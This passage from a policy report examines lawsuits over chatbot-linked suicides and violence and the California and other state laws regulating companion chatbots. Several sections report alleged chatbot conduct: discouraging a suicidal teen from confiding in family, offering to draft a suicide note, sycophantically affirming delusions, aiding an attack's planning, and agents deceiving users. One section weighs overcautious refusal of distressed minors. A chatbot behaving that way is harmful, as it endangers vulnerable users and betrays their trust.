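| Can the failure-to-warn claim proceed? | Yes, because Garcia said a warning would have led her to keep her son off the app |
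| Could Google be liable? | Yes, as the maker of a component and for aiding and abetting |
| Was the conduct outrageous enough for a claim of intentional emotional distress? | No |
| Does Section 230 apply? | Not addressed |

On the product question, Conway follows the distinction between the encyclopedia and the compass. The defects she had in mind included the lack of an age check and of a way to report harmful characters. She accepted that the words themselves had hurt Sewell. But Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* quotes her reasoning that the "harmful interactions were only possible because of the alleged design defects". Under that reasoning, a plaintiff can complain of a missing safeguard and still recover for the damage done by a conversation.

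Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University and a frequent critic of such suits, thinks the distinction makes no sense. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, he argues that a developer's design choices are part of its expression, and that nobody can describe a defect in an app without describing what the app does. He adds that an app cannot be defective for lacking an age check if the First Amendment forbids the government from requiring one. That last point became weaker in June 2025, when the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires pornographic websites to verify users' ages, though the Court's reasoning concerned sexual material and may not extend to chatbots in general.

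The ruling on Google could affect more companies than any other part of the order. Garcia alleged that Google contributed technology and computing infrastructure to Character.AI, and that Google employees had earlier warned about people reading too much meaning into a model's words. Conway thought these allegations were enough for both claims. Goldman worries that any developer that lets others build on its model could become strictly liable for what they build. Conway's reasoning is somewhat narrower than that, because she relied on Google's alleged close involvement and did not treat publishing similar technology as enough.

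A losing defendant cannot automatically appeal this kind of order in federal court. In their *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025), the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Electronic Frontier Foundation urged Conway to allow an immediate appeal. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free speech group, did the same in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025). No appeals court ruled. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in Colorado, New York and Texas on undisclosed terms. The best-known decision on chatbots and product liability is therefore a preliminary order by one trial judge.

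### Raine and the other suits against OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI on August 26, 2025. They allege that their son Adam started using ChatGPT for schoolwork and came to confide in it. They also allege that it discouraged him from telling his family about his suicidal thoughts and offered to help him write a suicide note. Unlike Garcia, they are suing over a general-purpose assistant that OpenAI never marketed as a companion.

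On November 6, 2025, the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project filed seven more suits. The plaintiffs say that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early, "despite internal warnings" that it was sycophantic and manipulative, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025). They object to the chatbot's memory, human-like mannerisms, flattery and constant availability, and to the way it prolongs conversations. Their lawyers attribute all the injuries to harms such as "AI-related delusional disorder", which is not a recognized diagnosis, as OpenAI's experts will surely point out.

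California courts can put similar cases before one judge to avoid repeated hearings and conflicting rulings. On February 3, 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy did this with twelve suits, including the Raines', in the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). OpenAI supported the plan, but the Raines, who had sued more than two months before the November plaintiffs, opposed it. Murphy also stayed the cases until a new judge took charge, which delayed arguments over whether the complaints were legally sufficient. No ruling on the central questions seems to have followed, though the group keeps growing. In October 2026 Tech Justice Law, as the project now calls itself, filed further suits that it expects to join the others, including one over the death of a 15-year-old (Tech Justice Law, 2026).

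Joel Gavalas sued Google over its own chatbot, Gemini, in March 2026. He alleges that two months of using it drew his son Jonathan into an imaginary war, led him to scout a possible violent mission and ended in his suicide. The claims are design defect, failure to warn and negligence, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a site that tracks AI litigation. Google replied that Gemini had told Jonathan it was an AI and had referred him to a crisis hotline many times, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide*. The court does not appear to have ruled on the claims yet.

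### Why the states are suing too

Kentucky sued Character.AI early in 2026, the first state to sue a chatbot company, according to Bloomberg Law's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*. In June the Florida Attorney General sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a case that includes a request to halt the company's model development. Eight more states sued OpenAI on October 14: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia.

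Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, find that the eight new complaints against OpenAI repeat much of the case against Meta. The states mainly allege that OpenAI told the public, and especially parents, that its products were safe when they were not. They also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent and using sycophancy to increase engagement. Their complaints go beyond the social media cases with allegations about AI agents that commit computer crimes or deceive their users.

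Under consumer protection law, an attorney general can often win by proving that a company misled people, without having to establish, as a bereaved parent would, why a particular teenager died. But the state needs a misleading statement or practice, so a company that was frank about its product's dangers would be harder to hold liable this way, however bad the design. The eight suits are still at an early stage, and nine state courts, counting Florida's, may answer the same questions differently.

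### Is model output speech?

Critics of the Garcia ruling think this question is easy. Goldman considers any string of words speech, whatever produced it. The American Enterprise Institute's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) also calls the decision a mistake. Garcia's lawyers argued that the First Amendment protects "expressions of human volition" and that a chatbot is a parrot that predicts responses without understanding them, according to Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends*.

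Conway accepted neither position. She faulted Character.AI for comparing its characters with those in video games, which the Supreme Court has protected, without explaining how the two were alike. But she wrote only that she was "not prepared" to call the chatbot's output speech "at this stage". Tech Justice Law's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Google, and Character AI co-founders* overstates the ruling when it says she concluded that chatbot output lacks the human intent that speech requires.

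The claim that chatbot output is never speech is too broad. Under it, a state could forbid chatbots to criticize the governor, and neither the company nor its users could object. Conway allowed the company to assert its users' right to receive information, and it's hard to see why that right should disappear because a model wrote the answer.

Plaintiffs' better argument is that people can be liable for speech, as they are for fraud and defamation. In 1997 a federal appeals court let the families of murder victims sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers. The publisher had admitted, for the purposes of the case, that it intended to help criminals. In 2019 Massachusetts's highest court upheld the manslaughter conviction of Michelle Carter, who had pressed her boyfriend by phone and text to kill himself. But in 2014 the Minnesota Supreme Court struck down a ban on encouraging or advising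 suicide and left in place the ban on assisting it. Under that distinction, a chatbot that explains how to carry out a plan would more clearly be assisting suicide than one that agrees life is hopeless.

Courts have also disagreed about addictive design. A federal judge in Illinois rejected claims that Roblox, a children's gaming platform, was addictive, reasoning that "First Amendment protections do not disappear simply because expression is impactful." Goldman criticizes Conway for not discussing this decision. If other judges adopt its reasoning, claims about missing age checks or parental alerts will probably fare better than claims about a chatbot's warmth.

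### Who is the author of a chatbot's words?

The plaintiffs argue that Section 230 never applied because no third party wrote what the chatbots told Sewell or Adam. Character.AI did not make the statute one of its main defences in Garcia, so Judge Conway had no reason to decide whether it applied.

A company could answer that users supply much of the material. They write the prompts, and on Character.AI they also create many of the characters by giving each a name and description. Other people wrote the developer's training text. In older cases about websites, some courts have protected "neutral tools" that only process what users put in. This argument has some force when a chatbot repeats a passage from a suicide forum word for word, but much less when it composes a new reply, because the statute treats anyone responsible even "in part" for creating information as a provider of it. Garcia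 also alleged that custom characters depend mostly on the company's programming and training data.

A ruling about advertising supports the plaintiffs. Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) reports that the judge in *Bouck* let claims proceed on the theory that a platform's generative AI tools can make it a "creator" of unlawful content. That ruling, too, came before the court had heard any evidence, and it does not bind other courts. Judges have also been moving toward allowing claims against platforms where users write the content. In February 2026, a California judge tentatively held that Section 230 did not protect TikTok from the state's claims about addictive features, according to Bloomberg Law's *California's TikTok Child Addiction Suit Gets Boost From Judge* (2026).

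Each side has to reconcile two arguments. Plaintiffs say that the company is the author of the chatbot's words but that the words are not speech, while companies would like to say that the words are speech but not their own. Goldman noticed that Character.AI handled this by relying on its users' right to listen, which let it defend the speech without naming a speaker. The plaintiffs' combination is easier to defend, because a company can be responsible for producing information without meaning to express anything.

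### Does suicide break the causal chain?

For a long time American courts treated suicide as an independent act for which nobody else was legally responsible. They made exceptions where the defendant had caused a mental illness that led to the death, or had a special duty to prevent it, as a psychiatric hospital does. In 1988 the California Supreme Court refused to extend that duty to pastors who had counselled a suicidal young man without sending him to a psychiatrist. A software company will argue from this ruling that it has no such duty either.

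The families can reply that they allege ChatGPT made things worse, by isolating a suicidal person and helping with the plan, rather than that it failed to rescue anyone. Suicide is also easier to foresee than it was, and OpenAI can hardly claim to be surprised that suicidal people use ChatGPT, since it has published an estimate of how many users show suicidal intent. But foreseeing that suicidal people will use the product does not prove that the product changed what they did.

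That second question will probably decide more cases. In its answer to the Raines in November 2025, OpenAI blamed Adam's "misuse" of ChatGPT and cited its terms of use. It also said that he had suicidal thoughts before he used ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. The terms are a weak defence, because makers have to allow for misuse they can foresee, and teenagers ignore terms of use. His earlier suicidal thoughts are a much stronger defence. The referrals could help either side, because they show that the safeguard worked but also that the system repeatedly detected a crisis and then continued the conversation.

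Garcia would have faced similar problems at trial. Sewell had been diagnosed with anxiety and a mood disorder, and his parents had taken away his phone five days before he died. His therapist, who did not know about Character.AI, thought social media was to blame. None of this would necessarily have defeated her claim, because the law does not require the defendant to be the only cause. In California, the defendant need only have been a substantial factor in the harm, and a jury can divide the blame.

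### Adults and bystanders

Product liability law covers adults as well as minors. Of the eight users in the Raine case and the November suits, only Adam Raine, 16, and Amaurie Lacey, 17, were minors. The others were between 23 and 48. The lawyers who moved to chatbots from the child safety campaign against social media are now mostly suing OpenAI on behalf of adults, so these cases could matter more for AI governance than laws that protect only minors.

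Age still affects what a plaintiff can prove. Jurors may expect a 48-year-old to know that a chatbot is not a person, and may assign the user more of the blame. An adult living alone also cannot point to a parent who would have acted on a warning. But in an adult's case, the company cannot defend itself by saying that the user lied about being 18. Delusions complicate the usual assumptions about adult judgment, because a person losing touch with reality may be unable to heed a warning.

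People who never used the chatbot are also suing. Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and himself in August 2025, after ChatGPT allegedly confirmed his belief that she was spying on him. Her estate sued in state court, and its case is now part of the coordinated group. OpenAI failed to stop a parallel federal suit, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

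Courts have long let bystanders sue over injuries caused by defective products such as cars, but a deliberate killing is harder to attribute to a manufacturer. The widow of a man shot at Florida State University in April 2025 says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. OpenAI replied that it could not have known what he intended and had no duty to give a warning that might have stopped him, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. In October 2026 she was still opposing OpenAI's request to dismiss the case, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. The alleged harm came from the chatbot's help to its user, so a design that protected only the user would not have saved her husband.

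### Internal documents and secret settlements

A case that survives a motion to dismiss usually moves on to discovery, where each side can demand the other's documents and question its witnesses under oath. In chatbot cases, this could uncover facts that companies may have left out of public accounts, such as OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o rollback. Emails and test results could show who objected to earlier releases, what safer versions the company had tried, and whether it picked a model because people used it more. Such evidence bears directly on risk and utility. Proof that executives knew of a danger and ignored it can also lead to punitive damages.

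Lawyers in the coordinated cases expected to question at least 20 OpenAI employees and collect terabytes of records. Chat logs are the most unusual part of the evidence. Garcia (2025) told the Senate that a chatbot's memory holds "a psychiatric profile of our kids". Experts for both sides would also have access to that profile. Courts can order the release of logs quickly. In April 2026, a woman sued OpenAI over an ex-boyfriend who she said was using ChatGPT to plan threats against her. A San Francisco judge gave the company about a week to hand over his conversations, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*.

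Judges often let companies mark documents produced in discovery as confidential, and many become public only if someone uses them at a trial. A settlement before trial can keep them sealed for good. When Garcia settled, the public lost the chance to learn what Google's employees had known, and other courts lost a possible appeals ruling on whether a chatbot's output is speech. Florida has a law against agreements that conceal a "public hazard", but somebody has to go to court to enforce it.

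Families still have good reasons to settle. A trial would have put Sewell's messages and medical history before strangers, and Garcia could have lost on causation. A company also has an incentive to avoid a precedent, and can afford to pay more than the individual case is worth to do so.

Settlements with states are more open because attorneys general announce the terms, and they can also insist on changes to the product. But these settlements involve compromise. Torrez complained to Fortune that Meta's agreement with the other attorneys general did not go as far as what New Mexico had already won in court.

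## Duty of care, disclosure and audits in chatbot laws

A lawsuit decides whether one company was careless, usually years after the injury. Since 2025, legislators have tried to set rules in advance for all chatbot companies, drawing heavily on social media bills.

The most ambitious idea borrowed for chatbot laws was the duty of care. In a statute, it requires a company to take reasonable steps against a foreseeable harm but lets the company choose them. Judge Conway found a duty of this kind in ordinary negligence law when she let Megan Garcia's case proceed. But another judge could disagree, and a family can usually rely on that duty only after someone has been harmed. Writing the duty into statute removes doubt about whether it exists and can let a regulator enforce it before anyone is hurt.

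Other kinds of rule deal with the same danger differently. Suppose a companion chatbot keeps a 14-year-old girl talking until three in the morning. Under a duty of care, a court would consider whether the company had taken reasonable care over late-night use. A ban on particular features might forbid notifications to minors, and the company would comply by switching them off, even if the girl still stayed up late. A disclosure rule might require the chatbot to remind her every three hours that it is a machine, although she almost certainly knows this already. A testing rule would require the company to study night-time use before release and record the results, but the company could then release the chatbot unchanged unless another rule prohibited it.

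A duty of care can cover dangers that nobody had thought of when the law passed, but a company may not find out what counted as reasonable until a jury decides. With a list of banned features, engineers know exactly what to avoid, but the law covers only what legislators put on the list.

### The models from social media

KOSA contained the best-known duty of care. The version the Senate passed in 2024 required platforms to use reasonable care in designing their features to prevent and reduce specified harms to minors, including eating disorders, suicidal behaviour, compulsive use, bullying and sexual exploitation. The duty applied only where a harm was foreseeable and the feature contributed to it, and platforms did not have to stop minors from searching for material on their own.

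An earlier California bill, the *Social Media Platform Duty to Children Act* from the 2021–22 session, was much narrower and concerned only addiction. The bill, which did not become law, would have treated a platform as careless for using a design that it "knew, or by the exercise of reasonable care should have known" addicted a child.

California's design code instead restricted uses of children's data that would be "materially detrimental" to a child, and required companies to write a risk assessment before offering a new service. The Ninth Circuit ruled against both provisions. Those rulings gave people drafting chatbot bills good reason to avoid vaguely defined harms and compulsory reports, but California's legislators still used versions of both.

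### SB 243 and New York's companion law

The first chatbot laws relied mainly on disclosure. Governor Newsom signed California's SB 243 on October 13, 2025. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026) sets out what SB 243 requires. Operators of companion chatbots must tell users that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might think otherwise. They must also have a protocol to prevent the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. If they know a user is a minor, they must remind the user every three hours to take a break, and must take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images.

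Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. From July 2027, operators must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. Early versions of SB 243 required outside audits, but according to TechNet, an industry association, legislators removed that requirement after companies objected to the cost and to disclosing proprietary information.

New York's AI companion law, S-3008C, took effect in November 2025, two months before California's. It requires companies to remind users every three hours that they are not talking to a human, and to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. *The Chatbot Moment* (2026), from the policy group Future of Privacy Forum, describes both statutes as a first generation of chatbot laws, focused on disclosure and basic safety protocols. Neither contains a general duty of care, so a company could comply with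 either one and still release a chatbot that encouraged a lonely boy to see less of his friends.

### AB 1064 and the veto

AB 1064, which California's legislature passed in the same session as SB 243, would have gone much further. Its original version required independent audits of AI products for children. The final version dropped that requirement and instead would have prohibited companies from offering minors a companion chatbot that was "foreseeably capable" of certain behaviour, including encouraging self-harm or violence and engaging in sexually explicit interactions.

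AB 1064 was stricter than a duty of care. Under a duty of care, a company can defend itself by showing that it tested its chatbot, fixed the problems it found and monitored the results. Under AB 1064, the main issue would have been what the chatbot could do, however careful the company had been. A language model can produce almost any sentence if a user tries long enough, so a chatbot that encouraged self-harm once in ten million conversations might still have counted as foreseeably capable of it.

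Newsom vetoed the bill because it could "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of these products. That was a fair reading of the text. Supporters could answer that the word "foreseeably" excluded freak events, but the bill gave companies no obvious way to know what counted as foreseeable. He promised to work with legislators the following year on another bill that would build on SB 243.

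### Adam's Law

That bill was SB 1119, or Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine. It drew on a ballot proposal that Common Sense Media and OpenAI had put aside. The Senate passed it 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4, according to the California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*. The bill's author, Senator Steve Padilla, spoke there of preventing "another repeat of the social media disaster". Newsom signed it on September 10, 2026. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) counts it among 13 bills on children's online safety that Newsom signed together.

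For much of the summer, the bill contained a true duty of care that would have made companies responsible for keeping their companion chatbots from posing "an unreasonable risk" of certain harms to minors. The version history at CalMatters (2026) shows that legislators deleted this duty in their last amendments. The table compares the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), with the social media bills.

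| Idea in the social media bills | SB 1119 |
|---|---|
| General duty to prevent harm through design (KOSA) | Deleted in the last amendments |
| Written risk assessment before launch (design code) | Kept, for each new or substantially modified chatbot |
| Protective default settings (both) | Kept, with new limits on memory and time |
| Tools for parents (KOSA) | Kept, and only a parent can change the defaults |
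| Outside audits and public reports (KOSA) | Audits kept, but the public gets only a summary |
| Control over recommendation feeds (KOSA) | Replaced by a list of things a chatbot must not do |
| No equivalent | Suicide protocol and reminders that the chatbot is a machine |

The law still has a clause that resembles a duty of care. A company must "reasonably mitigate" any risk to children it identifies in its risk assessment. The covered harms include foreseeable physical harm and "severe and reasonably foreseeable psychological or emotional harm to a reasonable child". But the company only has to act on risks it finds itself, which gives it some incentive not to look thoroughly. Families cannot sue over this clause either, which only public prosecutors can enforce.

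Most of the law consists of specific obligations, which apply from July 1, 2027. Unless a parent changes the settings, a chatbot may not send a minor notifications or carry memories from one conversation to the next, although companies have more freedom with memory for users aged 16 and 17. A session can last up to one hour, and a minor can spend up to two hours a day with all of a company's companion chatbots combined. These limits were new. Earlier in 2026, the Future of Privacy Forum reviewed the bills before state legislatures and found none that would set session limits.

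Companies must also take reasonable measures to prevent their chatbots from behaving in 14 ways towards minors. These include expressing romantic interest, claiming to be conscious, discouraging breaks, encouraging reliance on the chatbot for emotional support and discouraging a child from telling an adult about a health problem. The final amendments removed punitive damages, a ban on chatbots expressing "emotional attachment" and a duty to report deaths and serious self-harm to the attorney general.

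Legislators made the bill's clause on flattery more precise, but it now probably misses the more harmful kind of sycophancy. In July the bill prohibited "excessively sycophantic" responses, and defined sycophancy as validating a user's preferences or desires mainly to increase engagement. Business groups called this subjective and hard to apply. The final law prohibits "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context", which an engineer can understand more easily. This covers the more obvious kind of sycophancy, but a chatbot can calmly agree with a teenager's false belief without praising anyone. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, a warm tone made little difference to the effect of agreement.

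As written, the law also seems to leave a gap. It deletes SB 243's special rules for minors, apparently from January 2027, six months before the new ones begin. Unless another statute requires it, companies will not have to remind teenagers to take a break during those months.

AB 1709, SB 1119's companion bill for social media, is mainly a ban on features. It forbids platforms from giving users under 16 a personalized "addictive feed" or autoplay, and lets the attorney general add other features by regulation (GovBuddy, *AB 1709*, 2026). Platforms can keep younger users if they switch these features off. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, called the bill "well-intentioned, but deeply flawed" and said its definition was so broad that the bill would amount to a complete ban for under-16s (Lecher, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive'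 social media*, 2026).

AB 1709 sets penalties of up to $25,000 per child for negligence and $50,000 for a knowing violation, compared with $5,000 and $15,000 under the chatbot law, SB 1119. Families can't sue under AB 1709, but SB 1119 lets a child who suffers actual harm sue over violations of its rules on the crisis protocol, default settings and forbidden behaviour. Emotional harm must amount to serious distress.

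### How a child safety audit would work

SB 1119 requires an outside auditor to check whether a company has set up policies to comply with the law and followed them. A company needs its first audit by January 1, 2029, or before it releases its first companion chatbot if that comes later. It then needs one every two years, and another before any major update that its own risk assessment shows to be more dangerous for children.

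The auditor can see any documents reasonably necessary for the job, but the company may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. The auditor then writes a report on the company's safeguards, internal controls and tests of whether the safeguards worked. The company writes a summary of the report and sends it to the attorney general within 30 business days of receiving the report. It has 90 days to publish a shorter summary. The attorney general can obtain the full report only "for cause", and the company can redact trade secrets. The law keeps the report confidential but lets the attorney general use it in enforcement.

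These provisions don't require the auditor to talk to the chatbot, so a child safety audit could resemble a financial audit and consist largely of reviewing records of the company's own tests. Common Sense Media and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, by contrast, found failures by posing as children and recording the replies. Reviewing the company's records is still useful, because outsiders don't normally see its tests and a company will take more care over records that somebody else will check.

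California does not certify child safety auditors. A related law, AB 1405, creates a public registry of auditors, and from January 1, 2029, only those registered may carry out the AI audits it covers, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). They will have to supply information about themselves and follow rules on independence. The state has until that day to open the registry, and the first child safety audits are due the same day, so some companies may have to hire an auditor before anyone can register.

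The legislature wrote two versions of SB 1119's audit section, and which one applies depends on whether AB 1405 became law. Newsom signed AB 1405, so the shorter version should apply. It leaves out a requirement that the lead auditor certify the results under penalty of perjury, although the bill's official summary still mentions one.

Nobody has defined what passing an audit means. An earlier version of the bill, described in an analysis in the California Legislature's *SB 1119*, would have required the attorney general to write rules on auditors' qualifications and on how they should assess compliance. The final law has no such requirement. If a chatbot refers 97 out of 100 suicidal test users to a crisis line, an auditor has no official standard for deciding whether the company took "reasonable measures".

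Even a perfect test score may provide little information about rare failures. If a chatbot handles 300 independent test conversations without a mistake, the usual statistical rule puts the upper limit of its failure rate at about 3 divided by 300, or 1%, with 95% confidence. If ChatGPT failed 1% of the 1.2 million users who OpenAI estimates show signs of suicidal intent each week, it would fail 12,000 people.

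Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt from the audit requirement until 2032. Startups had complained that audits would burden them disproportionately. But the exemption probably covers most businesses that sell only companion chatbots, so the first audits will mainly examine general-purpose assistants from the largest companies.

### Other states and Congress

The *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) counted 98 chatbot bills in 34 states and three federal proposals. By the summer it listed 16 enacted state laws, five from 2025 and 11 from 2026. SB 1119 has since become law too. Support comes from both parties. Democrats introduced 53% of the bills that the Future of Privacy Forum was tracking, and Republicans introduced 46%.

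Oregon's SB 1546 is fairly typical of the 2026 laws. It requires companies to disclose that a chatbot is not human, respond to signs of self-harm, and remind minors every three hours to take a break. It also restricts designs that encourage dependence, such as rewarding a user for staying longer. It lets individuals sue, whereas most of the bills rely on state attorneys general for enforcement. Washington's law has similar aims but requires companies to remind minors every hour that the chatbot is not human.

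New York's legislature passed a stronger bill in 2026, S 9051, which builds on the language of AB 1064. The governor had not yet acted on it when Gluck and Fryc listed it. Some California advocates wanted SB 1119 to follow the New York bill and prohibit simulated friendship and affection altogether.

| Law or bill | Product | Users protected | Main duties | Outside audit | Who can sue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
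| SB 243, California | Companion chatbots | Everyone, with extra rules for minors until 2027 | Disclosure, suicide protocol | No | Anyone injured |
| AB 1064, California (vetoed) | Companion chatbots | Minors | Offer no chatbot foreseeably capable of listed harms | In original version only | Attorney general, harmed children |
| SB 1119, California | Companion chatbots | Minors | Risk assessment, crisis protocol, default limits, forbidden behaviour | Yes, by 2029 | Public prosecutors, and harmed children for some duties |
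| AB 1709, California | Platforms with addictive features | Under-16s | Remove those features | No | Public prosecutors |
| S-3008C, New York | Companion chatbots | Everyone | Disclosure, suicide protocol | No | Attorney general |
| SB 1546, Oregon | Companion chatbots | Everyone, with extra rules for minors | Disclosure, self-harm protocol, limits on encouraging dependence | No | Individuals |

The main bills in Congress differ on whether minors should be allowed to use companion chatbots. The GUARD Act would bar minors from them and require companies to verify users' ages. The CHATBOT Act would let minors use chatbots through family accounts that their parents control. By summer 2026, the CHATBOT Act had passed a Senate committee, and the House had passed the KIDS Act, which includes some chatbot rules. None of the three appears to have become law.

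Most of these proposals give adults little beyond disclosure and crisis referrals. Adam's Law would have done almost nothing for most of the users in the first group of suits against OpenAI, because they were adults. The People-First Chatbot Bill, a model law from the Electronic Privacy Information Center, covers adults as well as children.

### When a teenager hints at self-harm

In a hypothetical case, a 15-year-old girl has talked to ChatGPT most evenings for six weeks about her parents' divorce. Its replies have been kind, and it has twice suggested that she see the school counsellor. One night, 50 minutes into a conversation, she writes that everyone's life would be easier without her, then asks for help with a history essay.

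Under SB 243, OpenAI's obligation depends on whether that remark "expresses suicidal ideation". A cautious company would treat it as suicidal ideation and give her a crisis line number. Doing that and then helping with the essay might satisfy the law.

SB 1119 would also require a referral, but anything more depends on whether OpenAI decides there is a "credible and imminent threat" of suicide or self-harm. One ambiguous remark probably isn't enough. If the company did see such a threat, it could either notify a parent whose account was linked to hers or connect her directly to a crisis line. Lecher's report that companies must alert parents therefore simplifies the law. An earlier version would have required companies to notify a linked parent within 12 hours of any conversation related to suicide or self-harm.

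The difference is large because serious danger is rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company has a million teenage users and 1,000 of them are in immediate danger in a given week. A sensitive detector catches 900 of them but also flags 1% of everyone else, or about 9,990 teenagers. Only about 8% of its alerts to parents would concern a child in immediate danger. A stricter detector might catch 600 and wrongly flag 500, so more than half of its alerts would be right, but it would miss 400 children in danger. False alarms also do harm. A girl whose parents are alerted to a passing remark may stop confiding in anyone, and some children are in danger from their parents. The final law does not require notice to parents when it would threaten serious harm to the child.

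The law's other rules fit the girl's case less well. The default time limit would end the session ten minutes after her remark, and the law makes no exception for a child in distress. Memory would be off by default, although the company could still use information necessary for her safety, such as similar remarks from the week before. If she said she would rather talk to ChatGPT than to the counsellor, ChatGPT could ask her what she meant, but promising to be there whenever she needed it would probably break the rule against encouraging reliance.

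AB 1064 might have kept her from using ChatGPT, if it was foreseeably capable of encouraging a child to hurt herself. The general duty that legislators cut from SB 1119 suits the case better. Under that duty, a court could have considered all six weeks of conversation, and whether OpenAI had tested conversations that long and noticed her messages getting darker. The experts in the study by Yu and colleagues judged conversations in much the same way. But OpenAI would have had to guess what a court would later think reasonable.

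### Would companies withdraw useful help?

Critics of broad duties argue that this uncertainty makes companies refuse to help at all. Suppose one in 200,000 conversations with distressed teenagers leads to a lawsuit that costs the company $10 million. The expected cost is $50 per conversation, far more than the company could earn from it, and the company would be paid nothing for any suicides its chatbot prevented. The company's safest policy would be to give a phone number and end the conversation whenever a minor mentioned feeling sad, which would most hurt teenagers who had nobody else to talk to.

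Supporters of a duty of care can reply that abruptly abandoning a suicidal girl is also careless, and that a reasonable company would take this into account. This is sound in principle, but courts may not apply the duty evenly. American law has long been reluctant to hold people liable for failing to help, as California's Supreme Court was in the case of the suicidal young man and his pastors, so a family would find it easier to sue over something a chatbot said than over its refusal to talk.

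A better reply is that precise rules and existing law can also lead companies to bar minors. In October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would bar minors from open-ended chats. It was facing lawsuits under ordinary product liability law at the time, and none of the statutes with detailed rules for children had passed. SB 1119 has no general duty, but a company that bars minors avoids most of the bill's requirements, including the audit. The company still has to check ages and publish a short description of how it does so.

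OpenAI supported SB 1119 and said the bill "pairs strong protections with continued access to useful AI tools", which suggests that the company does not plan to withdraw. Its support is weak evidence of whether smaller companies will stay, because they have less money for lawyers and engineers, even if they don't yet need audits.

Legislators could reduce the incentive to withdraw by protecting companies that follow a tested crisis protocol from some lawsuits. SB 1119 offers no such protection. It lets chatbots give children information about abuse, neglect and bullying but leaves every other legal duty in place, so a company that fully complied with the statute could still lose a negligence case. Families would have strong reasons to oppose this kind of protection as long as nobody knows which protocols work.

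## Who counts as a minor and what counts as a companion chatbot

Adam's Law sets a default limit of two hours a day on companion chatbots for a 15-year-old but none for a 25-year-old. To apply it, a company has to establish which users are minors and whether its product is a companion chatbot. Legislators took most of their methods for checking age from laws on pornography and social media. The definition of a companion chatbot is new and differs from state to state.

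### Ways of establishing age

The simplest form of age assurance is self-declaration, where users enter their date of birth. It collects little data but fails whenever a child lies, as many under-13s on social media have presumably done.

An identity document is much harder to fake. But some adults have no government ID, and thieves may steal the documents a company collects. In October 2025 the messaging platform Discord said that hackers might have obtained photos of about 70,000 users' IDs. A contractor had been using the photos to review appeals over users' ages.

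Face estimation software, trained on photographs of people of known age, guesses a person's age from a selfie without needing a name. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested six such programs in 2024, and the most accurate was off by an average of 3.1 years on a set of visa photos. ITIF cites a more impressive figure of 99.3% for 13- to 17-year-olds from Yoti, a large age estimation service. That figure is hard to interpret without the cut-off age, because a system that requires further proof from everyone who looks under 25 will flag nearly all teenagers.

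Suppose an age-estimation program's errors average 3.1 years and follow a bell curve. With a cut-off of 18, it would pass about 30% of 16-year-olds as adults. A cut-off of 25 would reduce that to 1%, but 78% of 22-year-olds would then have to prove their age another way. The best systems probably do better with teenagers, but a company still has to choose between letting children through and inconveniencing young adults.

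Companies can also estimate age from behaviour. OpenAI uses signals such as how long a ChatGPT account has existed and when its owner is active, and gives anyone who seems to be a minor a restricted version. Adults mistaken for minors can take a selfie to get full access. Outsiders cannot easily measure such a system's error rate, because they would need real accounts with months of history.

Even a low error rate affects many people. The table uses an invented service with 100 million users and assumes that the system is wrong equally often about minors and adults.

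| Minors among the users | Error rate | Minors treated as adults | Adults treated as minors | Share of restricted users who are adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 5% | 500,000 | 4.5 million | 32% |
| 10 million | 1% | 100,000 | 900,000 | 8% |
| 2 million | 5% | 100,000 | 4.9 million | 72% |

The last row resembles an assistant that people use mainly at work. The system is no less accurate there, but so few users are children that most of the people it restricts are adults. Those 4.9 million adults would have to show their face or a document to get full access, so behavioural estimation reduces the number of identity checks but doesn't eliminate them.

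### California's age signal

California's Digital Age Assurance Act, AB 1043, shifts the job of collecting users' ages to the phone or computer. The account holder must enter the user's birth date or age when setting up a device, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. GovBuddy's *AB 1043* shows that the account holder for a child's device is a parent or guardian. The operating system then sends each app the user's age range (under 13, 13 to 15, 16 or 17, or adult) without revealing the birth date. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, with a transition period for existing users that runs into the middle of that year, according to IEEE Standards Association's *California's Online Age Verification Bill*.

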